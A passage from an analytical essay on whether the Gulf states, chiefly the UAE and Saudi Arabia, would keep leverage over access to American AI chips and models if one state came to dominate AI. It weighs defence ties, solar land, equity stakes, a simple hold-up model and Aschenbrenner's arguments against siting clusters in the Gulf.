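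That would put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in an awkward position, since both are American partners and authoritarian states. Whether to include them in the bloc would be a political decision. The UAE is closer to inclusion, having joined country group A:5 in July 2026, while Saudi Arabia is still in D:4.

Membership in a bloc might not be safe either. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, such as democracy, might stop a bloc from splitting again, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as hereditary monarchies, could hardly rely on that.

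### The pessimistic argument

1. The Gulf states get chips and models because the leading state needs what they offer.
2. Dominance reduces that need and leaves the Gulf without a rival supplier.
3. The leading state keeps control of its chips even when they stand on Gulf soil.
4. The Gulf's access would therefore become a favour that the leading state could withdraw.

The claim about the rival supplier is the easiest to accept, because American dominance would mean that Beijing had nothing comparable to sell. Soliman (2026) writes that the Gulf states could pursue their AI plans without Washington, by a longer and more complicated route through Beijing, but that is a fair description only of the market in 2026.

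If one state dominated AI, the Gulf states would lose the leverage that customers have when they can build an alternative, as they could with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A supplier that wants to keep its customers has to avoid frightening them into building a rival, but a dominant supplier of AI would not have to worry about this because nobody could build one in time.

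### Defence ties

The United States also needs things from the Gulf that have nothing to do with data centers. It has military bases there, which EnterpriseAM says have become more important since the war with Iran began. BIS called the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East in its July 2026 rule, according to Freifeld. An American president who withdrew chips from Abu Dhabi would have to consider what the Emiratis might do about bases, oil or the next campaign against Iran.

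But hosting bases does not seem to be enough to get chips. Bahrain and Kuwait also host American forces, and neither has an AI agreement like those of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The UAE got its better legal terms after it had bombed Iran, and it could not easily take similar military action before each licence renewal.

Dominance would also change how much the bases are worth. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If he is right, a dominant United States would need Emirati pilots and runways less. But manufacturing the new weapons would take longer than writing the software, so the United States would still need runways for its existing aircraft for some years after it pulled ahead in AI. Its allies would also still need oil to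 pass through the Strait of Hormuz during those years.

Defence ties are a good reason to expect Washington's need for the Gulf to fall slowly, but a weaker reason to expect it to supply chips. The Gulf states badly need protection, so Washington could offer that alone in exchange for the bases.

### Energy and land in a fast-growing economy

An economy that grew much faster would need far more energy and land to generate it on, so one state's dominance of AI could make the Gulf's main physical assets more valuable. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such growth might happen. First, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and headsets, and raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots would run factories that make more robots. Much later, tiny machines would build things at the scale of atoms.

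They estimate that the number of robots would at first double in one to a few years. One method uses the output of American manufacturers, which in 2022 was worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all that output were new factories, the stock would double in about two years, and AI managers might shorten that to one. The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and earns what a productive labourer would, about $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories would quickly lengthen the doubling time to about a year.

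Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also arrived at roughly annual doubling in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 Forethought interview with Moorhouse. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". The same could be said of Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note.

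In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than raw materials, to limit industrial growth on Earth. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet would be several hundred times the energy people use now. A commenter on LessWrong objected that resources have limited growth before, because for most of history the land could feed only so many people. If the commenter is right, land would become scarce sooner, which would benefit the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they have a lot of sunny desert.

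The UAE and Saudi Arabia cover about 2.2 million square kilometres, or 1.5 percent of the world's land. Solar farms on a tenth of that area, averaging 25 watts per square metre over day and night, would generate about 5,600 gigawatts, or 1.6 times the electricity the world produces today. The price of that power would depend on what the dominant state could get elsewhere. Australia has more than three times as much land, much of it just as sunny, and the United States has its own deserts. In the very long run, the dominant state could collect solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

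The Gulf's best chance comes earlier. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to speed up before physical industry does, which would create a period when the leading state could use almost unlimited computing power but still had to build power plants at close to human speed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that the wait for large gas turbines has already reached six years. If the United States needed to build power plants ten times as fast as now, and robots doubled building capacity every year, it would take a little over three years to reach that rate.

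The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due 19 months after the announcement and were apparently still not running after 17 months. At that pace, a site that the Gulf started when the three-year shortage began would miss at least half of it. To profit from the shortage, the UAE would have to finish the buildings and power plants before it began, and would be exposed to the hold-up problem described earlier until the chips arrived.

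### Shares, chips and who would enforce a claim

Gulf owners of chips and open weights can keep running both without anyone's permission, but old equipment would lose its usefulness much faster if one state dominated AI. Aschenbrenner thinks automated AI researchers could fit a decade of improvements in AI methods, a 100,000-fold gain or more, into a year or less. On that forecast, G42's first 35,000 chips running the previous year's methods would do less work than a single chip running the newest ones. His forecast is extreme, but even a 100-fold gain would reduce them to the equivalent of 350 chips.

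Gulf funds have a different kind of claim through their shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make them rich if American companies came to earn a large part of the world's income. MGX probably owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth $20 billion at the $2 trillion valuation of its first day of trading. If the company's value grew tenfold, the stake would be worth $200 billion, more than a third of the UAE's current annual GDP. Owning shares in all three developers also protects MGX if one of them fails.

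All three are American companies, however, so the rights that come with the shares depend on American law. If Anthropic refused to pay MGX a dividend that it paid its other shareholders, MGX would have to sue in an American court. An Emirati court could seize only what the company owned in the UAE, and Anthropic has no known data centers there. An American president can also freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets in 1979, and the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022.

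Those were adversaries, and American courts have long protected friendly foreign investors. The government also has a reason to keep that record, because it borrows heavily from foreigners. A dominant state whose economy was growing several times faster than today's would need foreign money less. Its judges might go on enforcing contracts out of habit and principle, but Gulf investors could do very little if the judges stopped.

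According to Forethought, a leader stays ahead by blocking sales of its best technology. MGX might then be unable to buy the newest model, even if its shareholding were well protected and it collected its dividends in full.

If G42 became an American company, it would have a better claim to be treated like other American buyers, and that claim would be worth more if one state dominated AI than it is now. But G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American investors to qualify as American. EnterpriseAM notes that giving up its Emirati identity would also undermine the idea that a Gulf company outside the two AI superpowers can be a major player at the frontier.

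### Four cases

The table sets out roughly what each Gulf payment would buy in four situations.

| Case | Capital | Energy | Land | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow US lead, as in 2026 | A welcome extra for developers that can raise money elsewhere | An earlier opening date | Sites without local opposition | Eligibility for licences |
| Decisive US lead, power still short | Very little | The strongest bargaining position the Gulf could have | A high price for finished sites, little for empty desert | Possibly a place among the states allowed to use the best models |
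| Decisive US lead, power plentiful | Dividends, if American courts protect them | Very little | Some rent from solar farms | Goodwill |
| Chinese dominance | A return on earlier investments in Chinese companies | Oil and gas sales, for a while | Very little | A handicap, if the Gulf has cut its Chinese ties |

In the first case, the Gulf states have two possible suppliers and are useful to both, although the American supplier is better. In return for their alignment, they mostly get permission to spend money.

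A decisive American lead during a power shortage would probably be the most profitable case for the Gulf, as long as it lasted. Alignment with the United States would also be worth more, because it would decide which countries could use unrivalled models. In a small example from June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised of Anthropic's most advanced models, two weeks after restricting them. Other foreign customers were not exempt.

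Once power was plentiful, the leader would have little need for Gulf electricity or money. The condition from the previous section gives a rough idea of what might follow. The supplier honours the deal while

(v − u)/(1 − d) ≥ g

In the starting case (v − u = 2, d = 0.9, g = 12), keeping the deal was worth 20 to the supplier, more than the 12 it would gain by breaking it, so it kept the deal. If dominance halves the yearly gain, v − u, to 1, keeping the deal is worth only 10 and the supplier breaks it.

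The supplier can also decide each year whether to put off breaking the deal. Waiting a year earns it another v − u, but postponing a gain of 12 reduces that gain's value by 1.2, so it waits as long as v − u is at least 1.2 that year. If a power shortage raised v − u to 3, the United States would keep the deal during the shortage and break it when v − u fell to 1. The Gulf states could probably foresee the break a year or two ahead, as American power plants opened.

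The result is a close one, and fairly small changes reverse it.

| Starting from v − u = 1, d = 0.9, g = 12 | Value of keeping the deal | Gain from breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 12 | Breaks |
| Officials care a little more about later years (d = 0.92) | 12.5 | 12 | Honours |
| Defence cooperation depends on the chips and adds 0.5 a year | 15 | 12 | Honours |
| The leader has less to gain by breaking the deal (g = 8) | 10 | 8 | Honours |

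The outcome in the last row is quite likely if one state dominates AI. A state with hundreds of millions of chips has little reason to take back 35,000, or to extract another billion dollars a year from Abu Dhabi. It might keep supplying the Gulf because doing so would cost almost nothing. But supplying last year's models would cost even less, and the Gulf would have no leverage to object.

If China became dominant instead, the Gulf states would have spent years cutting ties with the wrong country. China has little need of their electricity for AI, since it added more than 210 gigawatts of solar power in half a year. It does buy their oil, and would probably keep buying it until its economy no longer needed it. The remaining ties that worry American officials, such as Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh and Emirati investments in China, would become useful. Chinese open-weight models might not,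 because Beijing could restrict future versions, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn. The United States would be trying to catch up and would value Gulf money and electricity more than ever, so the UAE could get excellent terms on American technology, though that technology would be second-best.

China might also lead in only one part of the contest. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even after losing the race to AGI. The Gulf states would then want American models and Chinese robots, and neither supplier could assume their loyalty. That might suit them better than any of the four cases, if neither side made them choose.

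### What the leader gains and risks at distant sites

The Gulf offers the leading state extra computing power, which is worth less the more the leader already has. Aschenbrenner's forecasts assume that the computing power used for leading models roughly triples each year. At that pace, the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would be worth about ten weeks of growth to a country with 20 gigawatts of AI data centers, and about two weeks to one with 100. It would be worth less still if the leader could power the same chips at home.

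Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that building AI clusters in the Gulf was not worth the risk. He wrote that AGI would probably be trained and run on the clusters companies were then planning. A host with physical access could steal a model's weights more easily, for example by measuring signals that leak from the machines, and might pass them to China. It could also seize the data center once the race became tense, or threaten to. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He wanted the clusters built in the United States or in close democratic allies, and favored using American natural gas and loosening permitting rules to power them.

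His point about seizure is stronger than it first seems. Chips age quickly, so they would normally be of little use to a government that seized them, but if a few months of computing could decide the race, it would need them only for that long. It would also need a model worth running, so the danger is greatest where the leader keeps its best weights at the same site as the chips.

The risk of theft can be measured in weeks of lead, just as the gain can. If the United States has a two-year lead and stolen weights would wipe it out, ten extra weeks of progress would justify an added chance of theft of up to about 10 percent, and two extra weeks would justify about 2 percent. An American official would find it hard to guarantee that the added risk stays below either figure at a site with many foreign contractors.

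The argument against a Gulf site depends, though, on how much riskier it is than an American one, and Aschenbrenner thought the risk in America was already very high. He wrote that American developers could barely defend themselves against amateur hackers and were practically handing their secrets to China. If so, moving the weights to Abu Dhabi in 2024 would have added little danger. The argument gets stronger as American security improves.

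Several later writers bear on his case, though mostly without answering his point about the Gulf directly:

- SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that the Gulf states were becoming partners just as American grids reached their limits, and that their money would also pay for more chips in the United States. It attached the condition that Washington enforce tight security, which concedes part of Aschenbrenner's worry.
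- Dubach, checking the forecasts in 2026, credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power would be the main constraint. But a six-year wait for turbines makes his plan to run the clusters on American gas look slower than he hoped. It slows new gas plants in the Gulf too.
- *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the whole framing. Its author argues that describing AI as a national security race helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes.

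Events in the Gulf partly support that last objection. A government that compares data centers to nuclear weapons gives its enemies a reason to treat them as military targets, and Iran has already threatened Stargate UAE. But Iran also damaged Amazon's ordinary cloud sites in March 2026, so it evidently didn't need Aschenbrenner's theory as a reason to attack data centers. He also left attack by a neighbour off his list of risks, and that risk strengthens his conclusion.

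A cautious leading state would probably compromise by training its newest models at home and using Gulf sites to serve older ones to customers in the region, which would limit the damage from theft or a missile strike. The Gulf states would still have their data centers, construction jobs and a decent Arabic chatbot, but the leading state would deliberately keep them a generation behind.

### Could states without oil wealth copy the bargain?

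Hosting is the easiest part of the bargain to copy, because a foreign company pays for the site. The November 2026 rule on remote access helps a little. In the five countries it newly restricts, including Brazil, recipients headquartered in the United States need no licence as long as they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Brazil can therefore offer Microsoft hydropower and a site without pledging to invest in the United States, provided Microsoft doesn't rent too much of the capacity to Chinese companies.

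Owning the chips is much harder. A complete 1-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion, or $80 billion if Washington also required the matching investment it reportedly demanded from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. For a country with a $100 billion economy, the larger sum is 80 percent of a year's output. Such a country could perhaps afford a 50-megawatt site, which would take 4 percent of its annual output with the matching investment included, but it would have little to bargain with and would still have to apply for the licence. It would also lack the Gulf rulers' ability to commit huge sums with only a few people's approval.

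States can earn alignment with the United States without oil money, as India did when it joined country group A:5. But a country can't become strategically important to the United States just by deciding to, and few would want to gain that status through a war.

Copying the Gulf bargain also becomes less rewarding as more states do it. Power and land are available in many places, so every new host gives the leader another option and weakens the bargaining position of the others, including the Gulf states. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states pool their efforts instead. Europe did so with its satellite system, Galileo, but it began offering services only in 2016, after more than a decade of work. A group of countries that moved that slowly on AI might well finish after one state had become dominant.

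If the United States dominated AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan could expect better terms than the Gulf states because what they supply would probably take longer to replace. Forethought gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the smallest features on advanced chips and could not be quickly replaced. The United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could produce more of those chips by itself. Taiwan's chip factories are in a similar position. The United States could replace a power plant in Abu Dhabi with one in Texas within a few years, but it would probably need Dutch machines and Taiwanese engineers for longer. The Dutch and Taiwanese advantage would last until AI systems could do what ASML's engineers do.
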